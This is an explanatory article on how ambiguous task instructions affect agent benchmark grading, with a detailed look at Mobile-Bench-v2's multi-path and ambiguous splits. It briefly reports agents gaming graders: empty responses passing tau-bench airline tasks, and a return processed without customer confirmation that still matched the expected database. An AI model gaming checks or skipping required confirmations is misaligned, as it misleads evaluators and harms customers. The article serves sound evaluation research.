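# Partially ambiguous task instructions in agent benchmarks with several valid solutions

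## What a task instruction can leave open

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by tapping a phone screen, clicking through a website, running commands or querying a database. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well such systems work. Each task consists of an instruction in ordinary language and an environment to act in. When the agent stops, a grader (a program, a second language model or a person) decides whether the attempt succeeded. The attempt's trajectory is the sequence of screens or other states the agent encountered and the actions it took.

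Suppose an agent operating a shopping app receives the instruction "I want to buy a MacBook". Its trajectory might be to tap the search box, type "MacBook", open a product page, choose a configuration, and add it to the cart. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this record of actions from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. For the shopping agent, the outcome is the contents of the cart.

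Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the MacBook sentence for *Mobile-Bench-v2*, a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, by removing three details from a longer request. The full request was for a MacBook Pro M4 with 16GB of memory and 512GB of storage, in the Midnight version. The removed details, which they call slots, were the model, the memory and storage, and the colour.

A task specification consists of the goal, inputs, context and constraints, stated or not, that determine whether the work is right. An instruction that omits or blurs any of these is underspecified. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives examples for all four. "Write the summary" leaves the goal unclear because the audience and length are not given. "Book a reasonable flight" lacks a constraint, the budget. "Use the latest dataset" does not identify the input, and "send the report to the team" assumes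 the agent has the context to know which team is meant.

### Four situations under one word

People call all of these instructions ambiguous, and the word covers four situations that need different graders.

The instruction "Put the 16GB, 512GB MacBook Pro M4 in Midnight in my cart" specifies the result but leaves the steps open. The agent can search by name or browse the laptop category and filter, and both methods put the same computer in the cart.

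The instruction "Put a MacBook in my cart, any model will do" leaves open what the cart should contain at the end, since either a MacBook Air or a MacBook Pro would satisfy it.

"I want to buy a MacBook" is a different kind of instruction when the user wants the Midnight Pro but will say so only if asked. The designer has deliberately withheld a detail to test whether the agent asks for it or infers it from something else in the environment, such as past orders. Benchmarks of this sort often include a simulated user, which is a language model or script that answers the agent's questions during the test.

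The last situation is an unintended gap. "Put the cheapest MacBook in my cart" looks complete until the agent finds that the shop also sells refurbished machines. The task's author thought only of new ones, so the grader checks for the cheapest new one. This is a hidden requirement, a detail that the grader checks but the instruction does not state. Anthropic describes a real case from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which a task asked for a script without naming a file path, but the tests checked for it at one particular path. An agent could fail that task through no fault of its own. A deliberately withheld detail is also a hidden requirement, but a fair test gives the agent a way to find it out.

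The wording of an instruction does not settle whether it leaves the result open or withholds a detail. "I want to buy a MacBook" leaves the result open if the requester has no preference and withholds a detail if the requester has one. Published classifications, however, mostly sort instructions by their text. Pu and colleagues separate requests with several valid readings, each leading to a complete answer, from requests that cannot be carried out because they lack critical information. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, draw a similar line between ambiguous and missing information, and apply it to goals, context and constraints. In one of their tasks, the full instruction asks for a line count of a file. The ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary, and the version with missing information identifies the file but does not specify a deliverable. Their evaluator checks the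 results of both versions against the original specification, so a summary that many people would find suitable can still fail. In the vocabulary used here, both versions withhold a detail, even though the ambiguous one reads as if the result were open.

### Where requester and grader part ways

Let $R$ be the attempts that a reasonable requester would accept, and $G$ the attempts that the grader accepts. Ideally, the two sets are the same. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls this condition outcome validity, meaning that the task succeeds if and only if the grade is positive. When the sets differ, the grader rejects attempts that the requester would accept, accepts attempts that the requester would reject, or both.

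$$\text{false failures} = R \setminus G \qquad\qquad \text{false passes} = G \setminus R$$

A false failure is a valid attempt that the grader rejects. If the task fully specifies a MacBook and the grader compares attempts with one recorded trajectory that starts in the search box, an agent that browses the laptop category and adds the right machine fails. A false pass is an invalid attempt that the grader accepts. If the grader only checks for the word "MacBook" in the title of some item in the cart, an agent that adds the wrong model or a MacBook sleeve passes. A single grader can make both mistakes. One that checks only for a particular product number rejects the identical machine from another seller and passes an agent that also bought a phone.

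The four situations create different risks of a mismatch between $R$ and $G$. When the route is open, $R$ contains many trajectories that share one end state, so a grader that checks the end state is enough. When the result is open, $R$ contains many end states, and someone has to describe them all. When a detail is withheld, $R$ is small although the text fits many outcomes, so the grader may pass lucky guesses. When the gap is unintended, $R$ is wider than the task's author believed. The boundary of $R$ can also be unclear. Anthropic's test for a good task is that two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict, and for some open results they would not.

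Both errors are large enough to matter. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports false failures on Mind2Web, a dataset of website tasks whose grader compares the page element chosen at each step with a set of acceptable ones. Task success and element accuracy rose by an average of 8% when the grader also accepted elements that matched an acceptable one in tag and text but not in identifier.

False passes can be larger. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a customer-service desk and grades an agent by comparing the final database with an expected one. Some tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change, and for these the database should stay unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty responses therefore succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. They classify this as a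 problem of task validity (only an agent with the target ability should be able to solve the task), but it is also a false pass by the definition above, because empty responses do not help the customer. Yao and colleagues had already pointed out a subtler false pass, in which an agent processes a return without first getting the customer's confirmation. This breaks the shop's policy but still produces the expected database.

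A headline score shows neither error, and a false failure on one task cancels a false pass on another.

### Paths, screens and steps

Graders that look at the trajectory compare it with a reference path, the recorded trajectory that the benchmark treats as correct (often called the golden path). Single-path evaluation accepts only one such path, while multi-path evaluation accepts any of several valid ones. Either kind can run offline, on stored screens, or online, in a live app or computer environment. Single-path tests are mostly offline, because an agent working on stored screens can reach only those that someone has already recorded. Mobile-Bench-v2, however, stores a graph of screens for each app, so an agent can take several routes offline.

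*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard form of the offline single-path test. At each step the agent receives the task, the recorded page and the earlier recorded actions, and predicts the next action. The grader checks the chosen element and the operation on it, then moves to the next recorded page whatever the agent chose, so neither good nor bad choices affect what the agent sees next. If the shopping agent chooses the category menu where the recording used the search box, the step is marked wrong and the agent is shown the search results anyway.

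Such a test produces two scores, step accuracy and success rate. Step accuracy is the share of reference steps at which the agent's action matches the recorded one. Success rate is the share of tasks that succeed, and what counts as success depends on the method. Xu and colleagues require every action to match in single-path evaluation, but in multi-path evaluation they require only that the agent reach the final page. Under single-path rules, an agent that matches four of the five actions on the MacBook path has a step accuracy of 80% and fails the task. On the easiest of Deng and colleagues' three test sets, the model with the best step score in their main results got 52.0% of steps right and completed 5.2% of tasks. Part of the gap between the two scores is real error. Some of it may be due to agents taking other routes, but the scores alone are not enough to determine how much.

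Benchmarks quickly moved from matching recorded paths to checking end results. In mid-2023 Deng and colleagues released 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, each with one demonstrated action sequence, and Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Android in the Wild*, released 715,000 demonstrations on Android devices. Stored screens made tests easy to run and repeat, but both teams acknowledged drawbacks. Deng and colleagues warned of false negatives, since a task fails as soon as the agent takes an action that wasn't cached. Rawles and colleagues treated two taps as equal if they fell within 14% of the screen from each other or on the same element, so the phone's own back button and an app's back arrow counted as different actions even though they do the same thing. When people judged a sample of attempts, they passed more of them than the automatic check for a complete match did, so the team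 treats that check as a lower bound on true success. *WebArena* (2023), released the same summer with 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, checks whether the result achieves the goal and lets the path vary. *AndroidWorld* (2024) does the same for real Android apps by checking the state that the system stores. Checking end states removed many false failures but allowed some false passes. Zhu and colleagues estimate that faults in string matching made WebArena overstate agents' performance by 5.2%, and *Environment Maps* (2026) found that task-by-task evaluators of the original kind passed some hallucinated answers that a full inspection of network traffic would catch.

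### Several attempts at the same task

Language models vary from run to run, so benchmarks often repeat each task. Two measures summarise the repeats. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Yao and colleagues added pass^k, the chance that all $k$ succeed, for work such as customer service where one good day in three is not enough. For a task with $n$ attempts and $c$ successes, the estimates are

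$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and the benchmark averages them over its tasks. Let the agent try the MacBook task three times and succeed twice. Then pass@3 is 1, because at least one attempt worked, and pass^3 is 0, because one did not. For $k=2$ there are three possible pairs of attempts. Every pair contains a success, so pass@2 is 1, but only one pair contains two, so pass^2 is one third. With $k=1$ both measures equal the plain success rate of two thirds. The formulas assume that the attempts are interchangeable, which holds, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes, when earlier attempts leave nothing behind for later ones. Somebody has to empty the cart each time.

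Pass@3, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in three runs, and pass^3, the share it solves all three times, can rank agents in opposite orders. Huang and colleagues compare an agent that succeeds once in three runs on every task with one that succeeds all three times on a third of the tasks and never on the rest. Both have an average success rate of one third, but the first has a pass@3 of 100% and a pass^3 of zero, while the second scores one third on both. Real agents fall in between. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% of one group of 48 tasks and all three times on 31%.

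Open instructions make pass@3 and pass^3 harder to interpret. An agent told that any MacBook will do may pick an Air on one run and a Pro on the next, and if the grader accepts only the Pro, the agent will look unreliable. Withholding a required colour distorts pass@3 in the agent's favour. If there are four colours and the agent guesses instead of asking, it has about a 58% chance of being right at least once in three runs (pass@3) but under a 2% chance of being right in all three (pass^3), so reporting only pass@3 would make guessing look like a decent strategy.

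A simulated customer with no stated payment preference may answer differently from one run to the next, which changes the final database. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote each customer's private instructions until they were satisfied that only one final database was possible. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times to find the ones with suspiciously low success rates. GPT-4o's score on those tasks still fell from about 61% for a single attempt to about 25% for eight successes in a row. After that much checking, loose wording probably doesn't explain the drop.

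## Reasons for leaving an instruction open and for making it precise

How much an instruction should leave unsaid depends on what the designer wants to measure. Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026) is a guide for companies that publish software libraries and want to know how coding agents treat them. ("AX" stands for agent experience, meaning how well coding agents work with a given technology.) The guide recommends testing whether an agent finds a library with a vague prompt that describes a problem without naming any tool, and testing whether it writes correct code with a prompt that names the library. If an agent answers the vague prompt with good code that uses a rival library, it has failed the discovery test, and the company has learned nothing about how well the agent would have used the company's library.

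How precise an instruction should be depends on what the benchmark tests. If it tests whether an agent can operate an app's controls, the instruction can list every step. If it tests planning, the instruction must state only the desired result, because listing the steps would do the planning for the agent. Testing whether an agent infers or asks for missing details requires leaving some out.

### The case for openness

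Designers who favour open instructions argue first that real users leave out much of what benchmark tasks specify. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that developers had given to coding agents with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks of bug fixes and new features in real code repositories. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with incidental context such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark tasks were that sparse. The real requests averaged 1,427 characters, compared with averages of 1,672 to 2,776 across four benchmarks, but few described how the software should behave after a bug fix or why the developer wanted a new feature.

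Kim and colleagues kept only the first request from each session, so their figure overstates how much information an agent lacks by the end of a real conversation. The figure is still a fair comparison with benchmarks that give the agent one message and no chance to ask questions.

Phone users also give vague instructions. *MVISU-Bench* (Huang, 2025) used a questionnaire to find out what people want from phone agents, and made vague instructions one of its five task categories.

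Companies that sell coding agents similarly criticize existing tests. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Schmidt, who leads a team at the code-editor company Cursor, says that tests usually present a well-defined problem with its constraints, whereas real prompts leave the model to work out what the problem is. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* also criticizes "overly specified and detailed prompts", and the company wrote task descriptions a third as long as those of SWE-bench Pro. Cursor builds its own benchmark from its engineers' working sessions. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain says that this benchmark separates models better than public ones and more closely matches developers' experience. Outsiders cannot check this, because the tasks are private. On the current version, which Cursor describes as "ambiguous, multi-file tasks", the top model scores 65.4%.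 Readers cannot tell from that score alone whether the remaining third of the tasks are hard to do or hard to interpret.

A second reason to leave an instruction open is that tasks in graphical interfaces usually have several solutions, as Xu and colleagues point out. A designer could rule out all but one by dictating every tap, but the test would then measure only whether the agent can follow directions.

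Xu and colleagues also object to "overly full instructions", which give an agent no reason to ask anything. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes the equivalent point about tool use. When a task names the tool or spells out the steps, the agent never has to work out which of several hundred tools would help. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of office tasks with long and careful prompts, lists precise specification among its limitations, because people at work often have to put effort into finding out what the task is.

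### The case for precision

Anthropic gives the main argument against vague tasks: "Ambiguity in task specifications becomes noise in metrics." If the grader accepts only one of two reasonable readings, equally capable agents can get different scores because they read the task differently.

Anthropic catches such tasks by testing whether two experts would reach the same verdict. The experts should also be able to pass the task themselves, and the designer should write a reference solution and confirm that every grader accepts it. When a strong model fails all 100 attempts at a task, Anthropic recommends suspecting the task before the model.

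Two of its examples show how misleading scores can be otherwise. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computational research. A researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some specifications were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs the score was 95%, although the team had also switched to a less restrictive agent program, so ambiguity accounts for only part of the gain. In the other example, some tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instruction failed and did worse than models that ignored the stated target.

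GAIA (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a set of 466 questions for general assistants, makes its instructions about as precise as they can be. Each question has a single correct answer, which must be a number, a few words or a short list. A program compares the agent's answer with the stored one after standardizing the format. One question shows a photograph of a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard. It specifies the standard as Wikipedia reported it in 2020 and asks for a percentage with a plus or minus sign, rounded to one decimal place, so that the only correct answer is +4.6.

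This kind of precision takes work. Two new annotators answered each question independently, and the team accepted it only if both agreed with its writer. Although the writers had tried to avoid ambiguity, only 68% of the questions passed as written. The team repaired or dropped the rest. Mialon and colleagues estimate two hours of work per question, or more than 900 hours for the whole set. They argue that this effort is fixed and probably a smaller burden than many untrustworthy evaluations.

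In return, scores from different years and laboratories are roughly comparable. In 2023, GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% of GAIA's questions correctly, against 92% for people. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 4 reached 64.8% on the 165 public questions. The two AI scores cover different subsets of the questions, but more lenient grading does not explain the increase.

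Mialon and colleagues concede that some of their questions sound unnatural because they are so detailed. They write that a real user would leave out most of the detail, and a good assistant would then cite its sources or rely on the most trustworthy one. They did not test this skill because they saw no factual way to grade it.

### A precise result with an open route

GAIA specifies precisely what kind of answer it requires but leaves the method open. For example, an agent may search the web for the butterfat standard or recall it from memory, because GAIA grades only the final answer. Mialon and colleagues chose this design because different paths can lead to the right answer and they knew of no simple way to grade those paths.

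Anthropic recommends the same combination. In its guide, it warns against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designer did not foresee. It says it is usually better to grade what the agent produced. In one flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's author had planned, but the grader marked it as a failure. So the advice to write unambiguous tasks does not conflict with the first two arguments for openness where they concern the route an agent takes.

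The criteria can also be more precise than the instruction. Microsoft's guide recommends combining prompts that a developer would plausibly type with criteria that any two reviewers would agree on. "The code should use proper error handling" fails that standard because reviewers differ about what is proper. A usable version would specify which calls need error handling and what should happen after a network error and after an application error.

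The two guides seem to disagree about whether the task description should reveal what the grader checks. Anthropic wants everything the grader checks to be clear from the description, while Microsoft wants the scoring criteria kept strictly out of the prompt, because an agent that sees them will work to them. If a designer follows Microsoft and writes twenty detailed criteria for a one-line request, some of them may be hidden requirements. The designer can test each criterion by asking whether a reasonable requester would reject work that breaks it. Such a requester would reject source code that contains passwords or access keys, which is Microsoft's own example, so that criterion can go unstated. The requester would not reject work for using a different retry schedule or file name, so the designer should either state those requirements or stop checking them.

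When an instruction leaves the route open, some checklist criteria may not apply to the agent's solution. For example, a criterion about secure logins doesn't apply if the solution needs no login. Microsoft recommends a third verdict, "skipped", for these cases, because a grader forced to choose between pass and fail will choose inconsistently.

### The same tasks with more and less detail

Scores from benchmarks with vague instructions are hard to compare with scores from benchmarks with detailed ones, because the tasks differ as well as the wording. A few studies avoid this by giving agents the same tasks with more and less detailed instructions.

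*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) compares how well agents perform with more and less detailed instructions. Its AndroidControl dataset holds 15,283 demonstrations of tasks in 833 Android apps. Each demonstration has a high-level instruction, such as one to add an alarm for 6 am on Saturdays, and a low-level instruction for every step, such as "set the hours to 6", which the annotator typed just before performing the action. The researchers gave models either the high-level instruction alone or both kinds together, and counted how often the models predicted the right next action. The best model, which the researchers had trained on the demonstrations, got 71.5% of steps right with the high-level instruction alone and 86.6% with both. If errors at each step were independent, it would complete a five-step task 19% of the time with the high-level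 instruction alone and 49% with both.

On a larger test sample, the gap was about 12 points for tasks like those in the training data and 20 points for apps the model had not seen in training. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in navigating an app. But the scores probably exaggerate this difficulty because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the test gives no credit for alternative routes. Step-by-step instructions reveal which route the annotator took, while a model given only the goal has to guess it. A later agent, *ScaleTrack* (2025), scored 77.9% with high-level and 86.6% with low-level instructions, a gap of about 9 points that is open to the same doubt.

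Li and colleagues told AndroidControl's annotators to make the high-level instructions detailed enough to leave no ambiguity, so only the way to reach the goal was left open. AndroidControl therefore does not measure the effect of an unclear goal.

MCP-Bench also leaves agents to work out which tools to use and in what order. Its 104 tasks require agents to combine tools such as maps, weather services and medical databases, which they reach through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Wang and colleagues had a language model write each task in detail and then rewrite it as a "fuzzy" request without tool names or steps. One request is for a week of hiking and camping that starts and ends in Denver. The rewritten requests keep the values that agents need, such as a 20 km radius for hotels, so the tasks remain solvable. Every task also comes with ten irrelevant servers, which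 offer more than 100 extra tools, to make it harder to choose the right ones.

A language model grades the attempts. It sees the fuzzy request, the original detailed version and an analysis of which tools depend on which, while the agent sees only the fuzzy request. The extra information gives the grader a reference for comparison, but it could also lead the grader to mark down a good plan for differing from one the agent never saw. Nearly all of the 20 models used valid tool names at least 96% of the time, while their scores for handling dependencies between tools ranged from 0.22 to 0.65. That fits the argument that open instructions reveal differences in planning. However, the main results cover only the fuzzy versions, so they do not show how much leaving out the steps lowers scores.

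In a GDPval experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average by leaving out where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and what format the result should have. Professionals in the relevant occupation then graded GPT-5's work. GPT-5 did worse on the short prompts, and the team reports that it struggled in particular to work out the context. The experiment used an earlier version of the task set, so its scores can't be compared with GDPval's main results. It also tested only one model, and because it removed several kinds of detail at once, it doesn't show whether GPT-5 planned badly or merely chose a format that the graders disliked.

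A detailed instruction does not guarantee that evaluators will agree on the results. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's full prompts well-specified, but when two experts compared the same pair of results, they agreed on which was better only 71% of the time.

Kim and colleagues ran the most informative of these comparisons. They built 381 tasks from the two SWE-bench sets, sorted the sentences of each description by the kind of information they carried, and produced versions with different kinds removed, keeping the required fix the same. Seven models attempted each task three times, and their average solve rate was 6.4 percentage points lower with realistic, sparse requests than with the original descriptions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the seven, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The ranking of the models also changed, though by small margins. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, moving from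 1.0 point behind Qwen3.7 Plus to 0.5 points ahead.

Tests on four of the models removed one kind of information at a time to show which details mattered. For bug fixes, removing the reproduction steps, environment description, and miscellaneous details together lowered scores by 1.8 points. Removing the statement of how the software should behave lowered them by another 8.0. For feature requests, removing the reason for wanting the feature lowered scores by 3.4 points. Rewriting the full description in a casual style, with nothing removed, had no consistent effect. Agents therefore seem to work well with informal language and missing background, but badly when the goal is missing.

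Some of that 8-point loss may again come from false failures. If a developer writes only that the server crashes on empty input, an agent could reasonably make it return an error message or an empty result, and tests written for one will reject the other. The agents could not ask which behaviour was intended. The seven models also excluded the strongest available ones, which might infer the intended behaviour more often.

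Given these results, the amount of text in an instruction is a poor measure of how open it is. Huang and colleagues likewise found that a vague goal mostly stops agents from finishing, vague context mostly makes them use more computation, and vague constraints mostly lead them to break rules. Pu and colleagues based their categories of removable detail on which omissions had made agents fail. A success rate alone may not show how agents respond to missing details. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) runs 69 families of software-operations tasks with 32 versions of the prompt each, and records whether the agent changed the wrong thing, did more than the task required, asked a question or declined.

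### One task written three ways

Suppose a designer is writing an alarm task to test a phone agent. The imagined user has a 7:40 train on Saturday morning, and a 6:00 alarm would suit them. The designer could write the instruction in several ways.

| Instruction | What it measures | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| "Open Clock, tap Alarms, tap the plus sign, set 6:00 am, choose this Saturday and save." | Finding and operating the controls | Compares each action with the listed step |
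| "Set an alarm for 6 am this Saturday." | Planning a route through the app | Checks the alarms stored on the phone at the end |
| "Make sure I'm up in time for my train on Saturday." | Looking up or asking for missing details | Checks the stored alarm against a range of times, and records what the agent looked up and asked |

Single-path grading is fair for the step-by-step version because the route is part of what the user requested. An agent that sets the alarm by voice has not followed the instruction. The grader must still tolerate some differences, such as taps on different parts of the same button.

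For the second version, the same grader would fail some correct solutions. The designer should instead check that the phone has an active alarm for 6:00 on Saturday and that the user's other alarms are unchanged. Neither check depends on the steps the agent took, and two people would easily agree on whether it passed.

The train version needs the most preparation. The designer has to put the departure time somewhere the agent can find it, such as the calendar, and decide which alarms the user would accept. Without further facts, reviewers might disagree about whether an alarm at 5:00 is reasonable. So the designer has a simulated user reveal, only if asked, that they need an hour and a half between waking and departure and don't want to be up before 5:45. Any alarm from 5:45 to 6:10 is then correct. An agent that guesses 6:00 without opening the calendar would also set a correct alarm, so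 the grader has to record what the agent looked up and asked as well as the alarm it set.

An agent that passes the second version and fails the third can plan a route but doesn't find out what the user needs. Averaging the two scores would hide that. Microsoft similarly warns about mixing tasks that start from an empty project with tasks that start from existing code. An improvement of 20% on one and 8% on the other averages to 14%, which describes neither. If the designer can build only one version, the second takes the least work to grade reliably. The third is worth the extra work only if the benchmark is meant to measure how agents deal with missing information.

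## Mobile-Bench-v2: how it builds and scores open tasks

Mobile-Bench-v2 separately tests tasks that can be completed in several ways and tasks whose instructions leave out details. Researchers from Xiaomi and several universities released it as a preprint in May 2025. They published a revised version at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and renamed it *SMAN-Bench* after its four settings: single-path, multi-path, ambiguous and noisy (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The revised paper covers more models than the preprint and changes some of the scores.

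Mobile-Bench-v2 divides its tasks into three splits. The common split has 12,854 instructions that are meant to be complete. The ambiguous split has 100 instructions with details removed. The noisy split has another 100, from 20 apps full of advertisements and pop-ups. It tests whether an agent can get past interruptions, and its instructions have no details removed.

### A stored map of each app

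Mobile-Bench-v2 gets its stored screens from Mobile3M, a collection that Wu, Xu and colleagues built for *MobileVLM* (2024), a model trained to operate phone apps. They chose 49 Chinese apps with at least 10 million downloads each and installed them on simulated phones, where a program explored every app by clicking, scrolling and typing. For each page, the program saved a screenshot and an XML document listing the page's buttons and text boxes with their positions. Mobile3M contains about 3.1 million pages and 20 million actions, arranged as one graph per app. Each page is a node, and each action is an arrow from one page to the next.

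The program explored breadth-first, trying the elements on one page before going deeper. With about 50 possible actions per page, four actions in a row lead to 6.25 million pages, many of them duplicates. The program therefore compared each new page with the five most similar pages already in the graph. If the new page differed from one of them in fewer than five elements and less than 30% of its pixels, the program treated the two as the same page and drew an arrow to the existing node. For example, pressing "Back" in a submenu leads to the home page already in the graph.

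This rule lets different routes meet at the same page, which multi-path scoring requires. It could also merge pages that a user would want to keep apart. For example, a product page with Midnight selected might differ from the same page with Silver selected in only one or two elements.

### From recorded actions to an instruction

Benchmark designers usually write an instruction first and then record somebody carrying it out. Xu and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They take paths that the exploring program happened to record and have a model work out what a user might have wanted. They call the method GIAS, short for "Generating Instructions From Action Sequences". It has six steps:

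1. Choose a start page and a set of similar end pages, and sample several paths between them. Each path must include at least two types of action and pass through as few near-identical pages as possible.
2. Have a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, describe each page on the path.
3. Infer the intent of each action from the action itself and the descriptions of the pages before and after it.
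4. Extract slots, such as a song title or a date, from what changed between the pages.
5. Put the slots into one of 800 instruction templates.
6. Discard one of any two instructions that are too similar. A second model then checks that the path has no redundant steps.

The third step is needed because the log of an action can be ambiguous even when the action was not. On one coffee menu, identical plus buttons add a Hazelnut Latte or a Cookie Mocha to the order. If the log contains only "click plus", the drink has to be identified from the next page.

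The model's prompt includes a worked example from a shopping app. The recorded actions are clicks on "Skincare Set", the "New Arrivals" tab and an advertisement, which opens a product page with a banner offering free items. The model is supposed to produce the request "Help me find the latest skincare set that is on promotion" from these actions.

That request is plausible, but it is less specific than the recorded path. Several skincare sets might be new and on promotion, but the path ends at one of them. A longer example has the same problem. The instruction is to find a book called "The First War God of the North", view its ratings and reviews, and "add your own feedback under specific reviews". On the recorded path, the program reaches the book through three levels of categories, opens a review titled "Must-see masterpiece" and submits the comment "Science Fiction". Most people would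 search for the title, and hardly anyone would write that comment. If the grader compares the typed text with the recording, the comment is a hidden requirement. The instruction also does not specify which review to comment on.

Xu and colleagues had specialists compare the generated instructions with ones that people had checked and annotated. The generated ones were at least as good for 96% of simple tasks (up to 6 steps) and 92% of complex tasks (7 to 15 steps). The figure for complex tasks was 82.5% in the preprint. Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to templates with many slots, which can produce stilted sentences, such as a four-slot request to book a flight "containing" this week, Friday, and Beijing to Guangzhou.

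To save money, the team tested agents on a sample of 800 common tasks, one for each template, and corrected the poor instructions in that sample by hand. The published scores therefore come from cleaner instructions than users of the full set will find in the other 12,000 or so tasks.

### Accepting more than one route

Each common task can run in single-path or multi-path mode. In multi-path mode the agent moves freely through the stored graph, with a limit of 20 steps for a simple task and 25 for a complex one.

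To set up multi-path mode, Xu and colleagues merge the sampled paths for an instruction wherever they reach an equivalent key node, a state that every accepted route must pass through. They test equivalence in two ways. The first is the similarity rule from Mobile3M, which treats an app's home page as the same page even if its content has changed slightly since the last visit. The second compares the values of buttons in the pages' XML documents. Two browsers showing results for the same search term have reached the same key node by this test, even if they look quite different. Some instructions can therefore have valid solutions in more than one app, ending on different pages. For a request to play a particular song "on the music app", the grader could accept either of two music apps.

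An agent can click only a limited number of buttons on a page, but it can type anything into a search box, so Mobile-Bench-v2 cannot store the results of every possible search. Instead, each app category has a pool of 200 prepared queries, and any search outside the pool counts as invalid. The travel pool includes "Beijing to Shanghai" and "Ski resorts", and the music pool includes "Jay Chou songs".

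This limit can cause false failures. If the shopping pool contains "MacBook" and the agent types "Apple laptop 16GB", a real shop would probably show the right computer, but the stored graph has no page for that search. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cover the full range of text inputs. Multi-path mode accepts several recorded routes, but not every valid one. *MobiBench*, by Im, Jo and colleagues (2025), also scores several routes offline.

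The MacBook request shows how the grader awards partial credit. The user sets each of its three slots (model, memory and storage, and colour) on a separate screen, and an agent earns a step reward for each correct choice. The agent can reach the product by searching or browsing, provided the graph contains both routes. If it gets the first two slots right but picks Silver instead of Midnight, it earns two of the three rewards and does not reach the correct final page. A grader that checked only the final page would give it zero, the same score as an agent that never found the shop.

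### Removing the slots

For the ambiguous split, annotators write a full instruction, record a path for it and then delete the slots from the instruction, as they did with the MacBook request. They put the deleted details into prepared questions and answers, which they attach to the relevant screens. Each of the 100 tasks has at least five of these question-and-answer pairs, and the average path is 7.53 steps.

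Before each action, the agent may ask a question, but it can only get information that supplements the instruction. On the screen that offers several colours, for example, it could ask which one the user wants and be told Midnight. If it asks what to do next or what a button is for, it gets no answer, because it is supposed to work those things out from the screen.

In practice the two are hard to tell apart. For example, the full version of the ambiguous instruction "Find information about a movie" is "Find the most popular upcoming movie on Douban" (a Chinese review site). The prepared questions cover the app, the time period and the ranking, all of which are in the full version. They also include "In which section should I search?", with the answer "Movies", which is close to telling the agent where to click. Another answer is that the user wants a complete summary, which is in neither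 version of the instruction.

Xu and colleagues report multi-path results only for the common split and score the ambiguous and noisy splits against a single annotated path. The common split therefore tests whether an agent can find its own route when it knows what the user wants. On the ambiguous split, the agent lacks some of that information and has to choose the recorded actions. No reported result covers instructions with a missing detail under scoring that accepts more than one route, although users' requests often leave out details and allow several routes.

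Single-path scoring also reduces the penalty for not asking. If an agent selects the Air without asking which MacBook the user wants, it loses only that step, because the next stored screen shows the Pro anyway. In a real shop, every later step would involve the wrong computer.

Deleting slots also leaves a request's action and object clear, as in "I want to buy a MacBook." In *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 249 requests for phone tasks from 28 people aged 59 to 84 in China, and many were incomplete in other ways. About 19% were indirect, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it", which describes a problem without asking for anything. Another 13% depended on what was on the screen, such as "Screenshot this page." An agent that learned to ask for a missing colour or date might not handle these requests.

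### What the scores measure

The benchmark measures success rate, step accuracy, type accuracy and step efficiency. Success requires a full match with the reference path in single-path mode, but only an accepted final page in multi-path mode. Step accuracy is the share of reference actions matched in single-path mode and the share of step rewards earned in multi-path mode. Type accuracy checks only the type of action, so clicking the wrong button counts as correct when the reference action is a click.

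Step efficiency applies only to multi-path mode. For a single task it is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{S_{\text{actual}}}{S_{\text{min}}},$$

where $S_{\text{actual}}$ is the number of steps the agent took and $S_{\text{min}}$ is the smallest number of annotated steps. Lower is better. If the shortest MacBook path has seven steps and an agent first picks Silver, goes back and corrects the colour, it might take nine steps, giving an SE of about 1.3.

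The reported SE values do not fit this definition. They range from 3.7 to 6.2 for simple tasks, but these tasks have an average minimum of 5.62 steps and a limit of 20, so an agent that used all 20 steps on an average task would have an SE of only $20/5.62 \approx 3.6$.

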